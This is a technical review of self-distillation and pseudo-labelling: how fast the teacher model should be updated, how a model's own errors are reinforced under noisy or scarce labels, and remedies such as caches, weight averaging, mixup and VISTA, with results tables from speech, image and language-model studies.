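With a frozen teacher, the student moves a distance c and stops. With any other teacher, the gap between the two predictions settles to a constant, and both then move at speed kc/(1+kτ). The table gives the student's total movement after 100 steps at k = 0.1.

| Teacher | Distance the student has moved |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.0c |
| Running average, α = 0.999 | 1.1c |
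| Running average, α = 0.95 | 3.8c |
| Live copy | 10c |

A faster teacher therefore repeats the same push many times. This lets the student improve beyond the frozen teacher's limit if c points towards better answers, but any bias in c also accumulates. In practice c changes with the model, so the movement may slow down or speed up.

Labels limit the accumulation. If labels supply a share 1−γ of the target, a student with a moving teacher settles at a distance γc/(1−γ) from the label. This distance is c at γ = 0.5 and 9c at γ = 0.9, and it grows without bound as the labels' share approaches zero. Teacher speed should therefore matter most when labels are scarce.

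### Speech recognition with few labels

*slimIPL* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained speech recognisers on a small amount of transcribed audio and a large amount without transcripts. After initial training on the transcribed recordings, the model labels the others, using the most likely letter at each moment. The earlier version of this approach made new transcripts with the current model at every step. slimIPL keeps a cache of C batches and the transcripts past versions of the model gave them. Each step on untranscribed audio uses a random batch from the cache, then with probability p replaces it with a new batch just transcribed by the current model. The transcripts in the cache are therefore about C/p of these steps old on average.

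The table gives word error rates in percent on the harder of two validation sets, without a separate language model. All caches used p = 0.1.

| Source of the transcripts | Mean age, in steps | 10 hours of labels | 100 hours of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels only | – | 52.3 | 16.8 |
| Current model | 0 | diverged | 7.5 |
| Cache of 10 batches | 100 | 20.7 | 7.7 |
| Cache of 100 batches | 1,000 | 15.3 | 7.5 |
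| Cache of 1,000 batches | 10,000 | 14.0 | 7.5 |
| Averaged weights, α = 0.999 | 1,000 | 15.0 | 7.9 |

With 10 hours of labels, training on the current model's transcripts diverged, and the model began to produce empty transcripts. Using either a cache or averaged weights made training converge, and older targets gave lower error. The averaged weights and the cache of 100 batches, which have about the same mean age, gave nearly the same result. With 100 hours of labels, the age of the targets hardly mattered, and training on current transcripts also converged.

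The effect of the burn-in's length followed the same pattern. With 10 hours of labelled speech, a model that began self-labelling after 5,000 updates still had a word error rate of 91% at that point. It ended at 56.8%, worse than training on the labels alone. With 100 hours, the model recovered from a similarly poor start.

Some data can start the loop even when these settings are suitable. Likhomanenko and colleagues trained a model on telephone calls, including some recordings that contained only silence and so had empty correct transcripts. Training on these recordings made the model produce empty transcripts more and more often, until it slowly diverged near the end of training. The researchers fixed this by removing the recordings with empty transcripts.

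A 2023 follow-up by Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues, *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, replaced the single transcript with soft targets, the full set of probabilities at each moment. They expected the extra information to help, as in distillation, but the soft targets were much less stable. With 100 hours of labels, the cache had to grow from 100 batches to 1,000, and averaged weights needed a memory of 0.9999 or 0.99995 instead of 0.999. Even then, the best word error rate with soft targets alone was 9.0%, compared with 8.0% for ordinary transcripts. With 10 hours of labels, soft targets alone failed even with caches of 1,000 to 3,000 batches.

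When training failed, the model typically gave all its probability to the "blank" symbol, which means no letter occurs at that moment. If student and teacher both output blanks for every recording, their outputs match and the loss on untranscribed audio is zero. According to the follow-up, soft targets allow this because they treat each moment separately, whereas a whole transcript as the target requires its letters to appear in the right order somewhere in the output. Adding the ordinary transcripts to the loss made training possible with 10 hours of labels. Training on soft targets from a separate, fixed teacher was also stable, so the instability came from combining soft targets with continuous self-labelling.

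### Images with no labels at all

Self-supervised image learning uses no labels. In BYOL, from *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), the student learns to match a weight-averaged teacher's internal representation of a differently distorted version of the same image. The loss would fall to zero if every image had the same representation, and the averaged teacher alone does not prevent this collapse. BYOL collapsed without its predictor, a small extra network that predicts the teacher's representation from the student's. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained successfully with a live copy of the student as the teacher, provided that they kept the predictor and let no gradient flow through the target. DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), has no predictor.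 It subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs, so that no single output dominates, and sharpens them, so that they do not all become equal. A live copy of the student failed as a teacher in DINO. How fast a teacher can safely move therefore depends on what else the method does to prevent collapse.

### A live teacher that collapsed in five steps

The question has become practical again with on-policy self-distillation of language models, in which a model writes its own answer to a problem, then trains to match a teacher's next-word probabilities at each position in that answer. As in the fine-tuning method of Zhu and colleagues, the teacher has the same or similar weights but extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. Because of this extra information, even a live teacher's prediction does not cancel out of the gradient.

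*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) uses this method without correct solutions. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the consensus. The teacher's prompt includes one solution that reaches the consensus, the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per word. The student then trains for one epoch on all 32 of its solutions, including those that reached other answers. With a frozen teacher, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 66.0% to 76.5% on 83 competition problems.

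To test whether freezing mattered, they trained on 390 other problems with either a frozen or a live teacher and left the rest of the method unchanged.

| Measurement | Frozen teacher | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (%) | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| Training loss at step 5 | about 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of the generated text at step 5 | about 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Share of answers cut off at the length limit | 11–34% | 100% |

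Within five steps, the live-teacher run's loss and the size of its gradient were exactly zero, probably because there was nothing left to train on. The method skips problems for which no solution contains a readable final answer, and by then no solution had one. The zeros therefore don't necessarily mean that the student and teacher agreed perfectly.

The experiment did not include an averaged teacher, but Gkountouras and colleagues did try refreshing the frozen teacher between epochs. On the 83 competition problems, a second epoch with a new snapshot and new solutions raised accuracy to 77.4%, and a third lowered it to 76.4%.

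### Other language-model comparisons disagree

In August 2026, the critical review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) counted only one comparison of teacher update rules in this setting, but several others had already appeared. Many of them give the student's share at each update, 1−α, which this report converts to α.

The earliest paper supports a compromise between a frozen teacher and a live one. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an expert's demonstration in the teacher's prompt. Training was stable but gave weaker results with a frozen teacher, diverged with a live teacher, and worked best with a running average. Their main experiments used α between 0.95 and 0.99. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains models to handle private information appropriately, reports that a live teacher led to significant degradation within a few epochs,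 and uses α = 0.999.

*PE-OPSD* (2026) reports a similar result for an image generator trained for 500 steps. The frozen teacher worked well early on but limited later progress, α = 0.999 was best, and α = 0.9 substantially reduced image quality. At α = 0.999, the original weights still make up 61% of the teacher after 500 steps, so the best teacher moved very little.

In other experiments, any movement of the teacher was harmful. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) trained a model that already reasoned at length before answering. A teacher with α = 0.95 made the answers shorter and less accurate than a frozen one did. The paper attributes this to a loop in which the correct solution in the prompt makes the teacher more confident, the student copies this confidence, and the next teacher is more confident still. *Multilingual Safety Alignment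 via Self-Distillation* (2026) transfers safe behaviour from widely used languages to others. In its experiments, α = 0.99 already reduced general ability, and α = 0.95 caused a severe collapse in both ability and safety. The original model already had the skills that the student needed to copy, so updating the teacher could add little.

### Why delay is not the whole explanation

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested five values of α between 0.95 and 1 and found that the best value depended on the task. For mathematics, α = 0.99 gave the best overall results and 0.95 the worst, while for tool use the frozen teacher was best. They then compared continuous averaging with a teacher that stays fixed for ten steps at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on mathematics.

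| Teacher | AIME (competition mathematics) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.71 | 67.43 |
| Frozen | 56.42 | 71.88 |
| Replaced by the student every 10 steps | 57.50 | 72.94 |
| Running average, α = 0.95 | 34.38 | 65.34 |
| Moved 40% towards the student every 10 steps | 55.00 | 71.84 |

The last two teachers follow the student at almost the same average speed. After ten steps at α = 0.95, newer weights make up about 40% of the teacher's average, and both teachers lag about 20 steps behind the student. Yet their AIME scores differ by more than 20 points. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to small fluctuations that a continuously updated teacher feeds back at every step. The linear model leaves out this noise and would predict similar results for both teachers.

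Freezing the teacher did not prevent large losses in accuracy when the model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. Mathematics accuracy fell from 56.42% after the first stage to 34.38% at the end, and tool-use accuracy ended at 9.93%, compared with 48.90% originally. The running-average teacher with α = 0.95 led to collapse after the third subject. Reinforcement learning on the correctness of the final answer improved more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

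### When a live teacher works

The strongest evidence for a fast teacher comes from Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*. They put the correct solution in the teacher's prompt and also trained the student on shorter rewrites of its own answers, keeping only rewrites that reached the right result. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on four sets of competition problems.

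| Teacher | Mean delay, in steps | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy at step 200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live copy | 0 | 65.97 | 64.58 |
| Running average, α = 0.3 | 0.4 | 65.35 | 63.75 |
| Running average, α = 0.7 | 2.3 | 65.00 | 62.71 |
| Replaced every 10 steps | 4.5 | 63.47 | 62.36 |
| Replaced every 30 steps | 14.5 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| Frozen | whole run | 41.04 | – |

The frozen teacher does far worse than the moving teachers, but the differences among the moving teachers are small, and each row is a single run. The averages depend so heavily on the most recent weights that they are almost live copies, so the experiment does not test the slow averages that worked best elsewhere. The run with a new teacher every 30 steps was still improving when it ended.

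Part of the disagreement may arise because the loop seems to have strengthened Qwen3-8B's existing ability to reason at length, whereas it weakened this behaviour in the experiments with a model that already reasoned at length. Yin and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. Before training, its accuracy was 19.51% with the mode off and 62.08% with it on. During training with a live teacher, answers grew from about 3,900 to 17,600 tokens, close to the 18,100 of the reasoning mode. The teacher also became more likely to continue after a wrong answer and to write words such as "Wait" that begin a correction.

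Even a useful loop can make the model worse if it runs too long, a decline that the best-checkpoint figures don't show. Without the shorter rewrites, a four-billion-parameter model peaked at 60.00% after 50 steps and fell to 49.58% by step 200. A 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 22.57% at step 50 to 1.53% at step 100, then recovered to 21.94% at step 150. With the rewrites, the smaller model stayed stable for longer but also reached 1.53% at step 200, when its answers had grown to the length limit.

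In *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found little difference between the three kinds of teacher. They trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, also with its reasoning mode off, and normally put one of the student's own correct solutions in the teacher's prompt. Average accuracy rose from 16.67% to 27.50% with a frozen teacher, 25.83% with a running average and 25.09% with a live copy. No run collapsed, but none approached the 60.00% that Yin and colleagues reached with the same model and a live teacher. The two papers differ in their prompts, test sets and choice of training answers, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

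Zhang and colleagues obtained a much larger gain from a teacher that was ahead of the student. They trained the model for 50 steps, froze the result as the teacher, and restarted the student from the original weights. For each problem the teacher solved correctly, it supplied the targets with its own solution in its prompt. Accuracy reached 41.30%, or 52.50% when the first 50 steps had used a running-average teacher. The extra training does not explain all the improvement. On Qwen3-8B, with the same total number of updates, the restarted student began below an uninterrupted run but reached a higher peak. The advanced teacher helped most in the first 25 steps after the restart. When it was delayed until steps 50 to 75, accuracy was only 27.96%, almost the same as without it.

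## How early errors are reinforced, and what limits them

Reed and colleagues hoped that better labels would produce a better model, which would then correct more labels. Their warning about "a delusional agent" concerns the same loop making the labels and the model worse. Training a model on targets that contain its own mistakes reinforces those mistakes, which researchers call confirmation bias. A classifier can stop recognising a rare class altogether while keeping a respectable overall accuracy, without the sudden collapse that live teachers caused in some language models.

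### How one mistake survives

Suppose a photograph of a dog with small pointed ears is correctly labelled "dog", but the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 and "cat" 0.7. With the hard label as the target, the gradient for the dog logit is −0.7, so training raises the logit. With an unanchored target and α = 0.9, the target moves a tenth of the way towards the prediction at every update. If the prediction stays the same, the gradient after k updates is −0.7 × 0.9^k, which shrinks to −0.41 after five updates and −0.09 after twenty.

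The running average weakens the correction in this example but does not reverse it. The extra confidence in "cat" comes from training on other images, both real cats and similar dogs whose targets have already changed, because the model uses the same weights for every image. The label used to counter this increase but now has little effect. If the prediction for "cat" rises to 0.9, the average rises too, and training then works against any return to "dog".

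Some targets reverse the correction at once. A hard target that gives all probability to the model's top class turns the gradient for "dog" into +0.3, so training lowers the dog logit. Sharpening has a milder effect in the same direction. Squaring the two probabilities and rescaling them gives about (0.16, 0.84), which makes the gradient +0.14. When Brown and colleagues tried sharpened targets on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels wrong, the sharpening amplified early mistakes and training failed. The same method without sharpening reached 93.09% accuracy. Sharpening worked in the theorem of Dong and colleagues because the predictions for every cluster already leaned towards the true class.

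A wrong label can be reinforced even if the model initially predicts the correct one. Once the network memorises the wrong label, the running average of its predictions gradually shifts towards that label, and the target no longer helps correct the mistake.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how closely a network's predictions come to match the wrong labels in its training data. They fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier with ordinary cross-entropy on five versions of CIFAR-10, with 8% to 58% of the labels wrong. After two epochs, the share of training labels that differed from the model's predictions was within 3 percentage points of the true share of wrong labels. After 40 epochs, the predictions differed from at most 1.9% of the labels in any version. A running average of predictions started at that point would mostly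 have reproduced the labels, including the wrong ones.

Overwriting a correct label and learning a wrong one are separate harms, but most published accuracy figures combine them. In self-adaptive training on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, the final target favoured the wrong class for 5.4% of the training images, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many of those images started with a correct label.

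Overwriting is easier to see on clean data, where there are few wrong labels to learn. When Corn and Weinshall reran self-adaptive training with a ResNet-18 on clean labels, it reached 77.84% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 63.10% on TinyImageNet, compared with 78.66% and 65.37% for ordinary training with early stopping. These drops in accuracy are modest and may come partly from settings that suited another training schedule.

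### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging removes errors that come and go but keeps those that recur, and a bound in *Label-free steering* (2026) makes the difference precise for majority votes. A language model answers the same question G times independently, choosing among K possible answers. Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If Δ is positive, the chance that the vote fails to pick the correct answer is at most

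(K−1) exp(−GΔ²/2)

With three possible answers that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Δ is 0.2 if the most likely answer is correct, and the bound is about 0.5% for 300 votes. If the answer with probability 0.3 is correct instead, then by the same calculation 300 votes will almost certainly select the wrong answer. A classifier's predictions in successive epochs are not independent, so averaging them works more slowly, but the outcome still depends on whether the model is usually right about the example.

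Confirmation bias should therefore be worst where a model is consistently wrong, most clearly on rare classes. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods for noisy labels on seven medical datasets. For DermaMNIST, which has 7,008 training photographs of skin lesions in seven classes of very uneven size, they corrupted about 20% of the labels and averaged accuracy over the last five epochs.

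Ordinary training reached 79.97%, compared with 73.08% for co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other, and 66.72% for DivideMix. Co-teaching kept almost every correct label in the largest class. In two minority classes it discarded all the correct labels early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. The networks had learned so little about these classes that their correct labels had higher losses than most wrong labels in other classes.

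DISC, which keeps labels that the model predicts confidently and replaces some of the others, did better overall, at 79.49%. It had the highest accuracy on the largest class, where it corrected nearly all the wrong labels, but it discarded every correct label in one minority class. These methods select examples instead of averaging predictions, but a running average would probably make similar mistakes, since a network that never predicts a class will overwrite that class's labels.

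Errors made in real clinics had a similar effect. In DRTiD, a dataset of retinal photographs, community health workers labelled the training images and an expert consensus provided the test labels. At the end of training, accuracy was 46.36% with ordinary cross-entropy, 45.22% with DISC and 38.25% with Co-teaching. DISC recognised only one of the five grades of disease, with close to zero accuracy on the other four.

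### Label noise that resembles the model's own mistakes

Brown and colleagues wanted label noise that correct labels would outweigh less easily than random errors, so they trained a small network on clean CIFAR-10 and used its mistakes to choose the wrong labels. If the network often mistook ships for aeroplanes, they labelled many ships "aeroplane".

| Share of labels wrong | Test accuracy (%) |
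|---|---|
| 20% | 95.34 |
| 40% | 94.82 |
| 60% | 93.99 |
| 65% | 80.55 |
| 70% | 72.12 |
| 72% | 59.70 |

The drop after 60% came when wrong labels formed a local majority. At 65%, more automobiles than trucks were labeled "truck". With random errors, the same method still reached 93.09% accuracy when 80% of the labels were wrong.

Ma and colleagues generated a related kind of label noise. They trained a classifier on the clean test set, removed the true class from its predictions for each training image, and drew a wrong label from the remaining probabilities. The image therefore affects which wrong label it gets, but not its chance of getting one. The next table gives the accuracy at the best epoch on PathMNIST, a fairly balanced set of tissue images in nine classes, at a nominal noise rate of 50%.

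| Method | Random errors | Errors drawn from a model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.82 | 76.63 |
| DISC | 93.80 | 86.83 |
| DivideMix | 95.26 | 92.29 |
| Co-teaching | 92.78 | 91.93 |

By the last epochs, ordinary training had fallen to similar levels on both kinds of noise, 52.25% and 56.54%. But before the network memorised the labels, its predictions were already much worse with errors that resembled a model's own confusions than with the other kind, and every method that corrects labels depends on those early predictions. The correcting methods still helped a great deal on this balanced dataset. Co-teaching had an advantage because it used the true noise rate, which practitioners rarely know, to decide how many examples to keep.

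### Poor starting points

A model too small for its task also makes persistent mistakes, which probably explains why self-adaptive training did worse than ordinary training in networks about ten times smaller than a standard ResNet-18. Averaging predictions over more epochs would not correct these mistakes, because they come from limited capacity rather than from fluctuations from epoch to epoch.

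The degenerate solutions that Laine and Aila encountered have a different cause. Their consistency term penalises differences between two predictions for the same image, so it is zero for a network that gives every image the same output. If the term's weight rises before the network has learned from the labels to separate the classes, giving every image the same output is the easiest way to lower the loss. The network then has difficulty leaving this solution, because outputs that differ between classes also begin to vary with the random distortions, and the term penalises that variation.

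Models trained on very few labels have both difficulties at once. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied this case with pseudo-labels, which are targets that a model generates for unlabelled examples. Their network trained on only the labelled images for ten epochs, then on all the images. At the end of each epoch, its predictions replaced the targets of the unlabelled images.

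"Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning" measures confirmation bias as the average cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's predictions on the images it misclassifies. With ten classes, this is 2.3 if every class gets the same probability and about 4.15 if one class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. In naive pseudo-labelling, the measure rose sharply during training, so the network was becoming more certain of its wrong answers.

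Mixup, the blending technique also used in ELR+, reduced it, as did including at least 16 labelled images in each batch of 100. With 500 labels, a random batch contains only about one labelled image. The table gives validation error in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
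| Minimum of 16 labelled images | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 500 labels, naive pseudo-labelling was probably worse than training on the labelled images alone. That baseline had a test error of 43.64%, though it used stronger image distortions and dropout.

The error also depended on the network. With both changes and 500 labels, the error was 29.50% for a residual network with 1.5 million weights and 13.90% for one with 11 million. Size does not fully explain the difference, because a plain 13-layer network with 3 million weights reached 13.68%. Adding dropout and random colour changes reduced the smallest network's error to 10.94%.

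Arazo and colleagues also used two loss terms, one that pushes predictions towards certainty and one that spreads them evenly across the classes. With a strong certainty term and a weak balancing term, the error with 500 labels rose to 83.96%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Strengthening the balancing term as well reduced the error to 23.40%. The balancing term assumes that the classes are equally common, so it would not suit data like the skin lesions.

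### Remedies and their costs

Burn-in and ramp-up require no extra computation. How much they help depends on timing, because most of the damage happens early. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) added pseudo-labels from clustering the images and found that they helped more when introduced early in training. Waiting too long also does harm when some labels are wrong, as the burn-in results for self-adaptive training showed.

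Keeping a share of the original label limits how far the model can drift. In Arazo and colleagues' experiments, a minimum number of labelled images per batch served the same purpose, and because those labels were correct, keeping them did not risk preserving mistakes. But with 500 labels, raising the minimum from 16 to 64 increased the error from 13.68% to 19.40%, perhaps because the network saw the same few images too often.

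Confidence weighting and filtering reduce the influence of uncertain predictions. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes three common filters for pseudo-labels: FixMatch uses a fixed confidence threshold, FlexMatch adapts the threshold to each class, and FreeMatch adjusts it during training. All three still let through wrong predictions that the model makes with high confidence.

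Filters that remove unreliable pseudo-labels also reject many of the examples from which the model could learn most. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) applied a filter to photographs of clouds. Between 94.6% and 97.7% of the accepted pseudo-labels were correct, depending on how many true labels the model started with. But relatively few of them were for cloud types that the model still confused, such as stratocumulus and cumulonimbus. The main limitation was how little new information the pseudo-labels added, more than their errors.

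A separate threshold for each class can partly fix this. Ma and colleagues added class-specific thresholds to DISC, along with label smoothing during burn-in and a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. Final accuracy rose from 45.22% to 57.18% on DRTiD and from 54.00% to 68.47% on another set of retinal photographs, beating ordinary training on both. Because they made all three changes together, the thresholds may account for only part of the gain.

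Training a second network can catch mistakes that only one of the two makes, but it takes roughly twice the compute. *Adapt, Agree, Aggregate* (2025) trains several models on graph data and gives each a random subset of the confident pseudo-labels, with a smaller subset when the models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct when the networks share an architecture and training labels, because the same examples tend to be hard for all of them. In Co-teaching, for example, both networks neglected the same rare skin lesions. In the ablation of ELR+, a second network by itself added only about one point.

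The evidence for mixup is stronger. It was the most effective single change for Arazo and colleagues, and it made the largest difference to ELR+ at 80% noise. Mixup makes it harder for the network to fit any one target exactly, whether the target comes from an annotator or from the model. Arazo and colleagues compute the new targets from unmixed images, which requires an additional pass through the network for each batch.

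Averaging the teacher's weights substantially improved Brown and colleagues' method. At 80% random noise on CIFAR-10, one version reached 91.90% accuracy with averaging and 67.23% without it. Averaging requires storing a second copy of the weights.

### VISTA: choosing which past predictions to keep

Most of these remedies treat all of the model's past predictions alike, or weight them by age or confidence. Corn and Weinshall's validation-based method, VISTA, is more selective. Its premise is that a network can forget what it had correctly learned about some images while its overall accuracy keeps rising.

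After each epoch, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It ranks all checkpoints, the saved states from each epoch so far, by validation accuracy.
2. Going from the most to the least accurate, it counts the validation images that each checkpoint classifies correctly and that no higher-ranked checkpoint does. This number is the checkpoint's marginal coverage.
3. It divides the counts by their total to obtain weights.
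4. It averages the checkpoints' predictions for each training image using these weights.
5. It mixes the result with the hard label to form the target for the next epoch.

For example, suppose there are ten validation images and three checkpoints. The best checkpoint classifies images 1 to 7 correctly, the second-best images 3 to 8, and the worst images 5 to 8. Their marginal coverage is 7, 1 and 0, because the second-best adds only image 8 and the worst adds no new images. The weights are therefore 7/8, 1/8 and 0.

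The prediction weight follows a fixed schedule,

γ = (1 − e^(−2u)) / (1 − e^(−2))

where u rises from 0 to 1 over the run. The label's share is 100% at first, 27% halfway through and zero at the end. A wrong label can therefore disappear from the target, unless the highly weighted checkpoints have already learned to predict it.

The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. Knowledge Fusion is an earlier method that also selects checkpoints using a validation set, but it has to run several of them at test time.

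| Training labels | Ordinary training, stopped early | Self-adaptive training | Knowledge Fusion | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.66 | 77.84 | 79.13 | 80.25 |
| 20% symmetric noise | 64.98 | 71.97 | 72.80 | 74.09 |
| 40% symmetric noise | 59.37 | 66.67 | 67.00 | 69.75 |
| 20% asymmetric noise | 66.61 | 74.43 | 74.20 | 75.61 |
| 40% asymmetric noise | 49.57 | 63.26 | 62.10 | 67.17 |

With human labels, about 40% of which were wrong, VISTA reached 63.92% accuracy, compared with 54.53% for ordinary training. On TinyImageNet, VISTA beat ordinary training by 3.5 points with clean labels and by 8.6 points with 40% symmetric noise.

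The comparison with self-adaptive training is less certain than it appears in the table. Huang and colleagues had reported 71.38% accuracy for that method at 40% random label noise, higher than VISTA's 69.75%, but they used a larger network. Corn and Weinshall retrained it on their own schedule, which resets the learning rate every 40 epochs when labels are noisy.

An ablation supports weighting by marginal coverage. At 40% asymmetric noise, accuracy dropped from 67.17% to 62.37% when validation accuracy alone set the weights, and to 64.18% when the algorithm counted coverage backwards from the newest checkpoint instead of starting with the most accurate one. Applying the coverage weights to the network's parameters instead of its predictions gave 76.60% on clean data, which was below ordinary training.

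Increasing γ during training is just as important. At 40% symmetric noise, a constant γ of 0.5 gave 61.68% accuracy, only 2.3 points above the 59.39% from hard labels alone. With γ = 1 from the beginning, accuracy was 0.94%, about the same as random guessing among 100 classes, because the network had no labels to learn from, only its own untrained predictions. Increasing γ on a linear, cosine or exponential schedule gave between 69.2% and 69.8%.

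Corn and Weinshall also measured forgetting as the share of validation images that an earlier checkpoint classified correctly and the final model did not. This share averaged 10.60% across checkpoints in ordinary training and 2.97% with VISTA.

CutMix alone provides much of VISTA's accuracy gain with less compute. CutMix, a relative of mixup, pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. On clean CIFAR-100, ordinary training with CutMix reached 80.75% and VISTA with CutMix reached 80.74%, so VISTA added nothing. At 20% symmetric noise, ordinary training with CutMix reached 73.60% and VISTA with CutMix reached 74.45%. At 40% symmetric noise, CutMix alone raised accuracy from 59.37% to 67.15%, which is three-quarters of VISTA's gain.

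VISTA's main extra requirement is storage. One checkpoint's predictions for CIFAR-100 take about 20 megabytes, and the basic version kept up to 176 sets of them, or 3.5 gigabytes. A lighter version drops checkpoints with very little marginal coverage. It never needed more than 12 checkpoints, and its accuracy was within 0.3 points of the basic version's. Corn and Weinshall proved that dropping a checkpoint with zero coverage is always safe. New checkpoints can only add to the set of images that the higher-ranked ones classify correctly, so the dropped checkpoint's coverage can never become positive again.

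The validation labels contain the same kind of noise as the training labels. Corn and Weinshall show that validation accuracy still follows test accuracy under symmetric and asymmetric noise. But if annotators consistently give some images the wrong label, learning this mistake raises a checkpoint's validation accuracy, and VISTA can then preserve the error as effectively as correct knowledge.

### Why no label share suits every example

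When a photograph is labelled "cat" and the model keeps predicting "dog", the photograph may show a mislabelled dog or an unusual cat. A target built only from the label and past predictions is the same in both cases, so giving the label enough weight to keep the model from overriding a correct label also keeps it from correcting a wrong one.

A short calculation shows when it helps to overrule the label. Suppose that a share ρ of the labels is wrong and that the model classifies a share a of the images correctly, independently of the labelling mistakes. The label is right and the model wrong for (1−ρ)(1−a) of the images, and the reverse holds for ρa. Replacing all the disputed labels with predictions reduces the number of errors only if ρa is larger, which simplifies to

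a > 1 − ρ

Overruling labels with the model's predictions helps only where the model is more accurate than the labels. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. In a common class that the model gets right 95% of the time, the label is right in only 17% of the cases where the two disagree and one of them is right, so overruling it is a good policy. In a rare class that the model gets right 30% of the time, the label is right in 90% of such cases, and the same policy would usually replace a correct label with a wrong prediction.

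The ideal label share therefore varies between classes and between images, and setting it requires knowing how often the model is right. We can estimate this from noisy labels only when the labeling errors are random, not systematic. For example, if sellers list most safety shoes as ankle boots, the training data look the same as if the marketplace's ankle boot category really included safety shoes.

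A trained model retains some information about wrong labels even after its predictions agree with them. Li and colleagues look at how each example's gradient is distributed over the weights, ignoring its overall size. They flag a label if this pattern fits better when they switch the example to the most similar other class. Once the network had fitted its wrong labels, this test found between 31% and 72% of them, and nearly all the labels it flagged were wrong. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy by an average of 11.5 points across 22 settings.

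The test is weakest on the mistakes that matter most for confirmation bias. With human labels for CIFAR-100, which groups its classes into broader categories, it detected 54% of the errors that crossed between categories but only 28% of those within one. On another set of human labels, for CIFAR-10, it detected 39% of the errors on clear images but only 11–18% on images that at least a tenth of annotators had misclassified.

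A small set of correct labels provides the missing information. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* uses verified labels for 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in its CIFAR experiments. The method needs pairs of wrong and correct labels, but the verified images have only correct ones. It therefore adds a second output layer that learns to predict the noisy labels, and uses this layer to simulate the labels that the verified images would have received. A small network then learns to recover the true label from the simulated one and the image's features. Training this network takes about 1% of the total time, so the main extra work is verifying the labels.

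Correcting targets with labelled data does not always help, however. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* found that adding learned correction alone to a method that already filters by confidence did not improve accuracy and could lower it. Correction worked best when combined with a score for selecting useful examples.

Correct labels are also needed to check whether a remedy has worked. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors to look for wrong labels among 870,514 apps in a dataset for predicting which apps the store will remove. All three flagged 7,598 of the apps. Removing those apps from the training data or reversing their labels did not improve the model. One reason is that they make up less than 1% of the data. Another is that many may be difficult but correctly labelled cases that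 help define the boundary between the classes. The test labels also contain mistakes, so a model that had learned to correct them would score lower for doing so.
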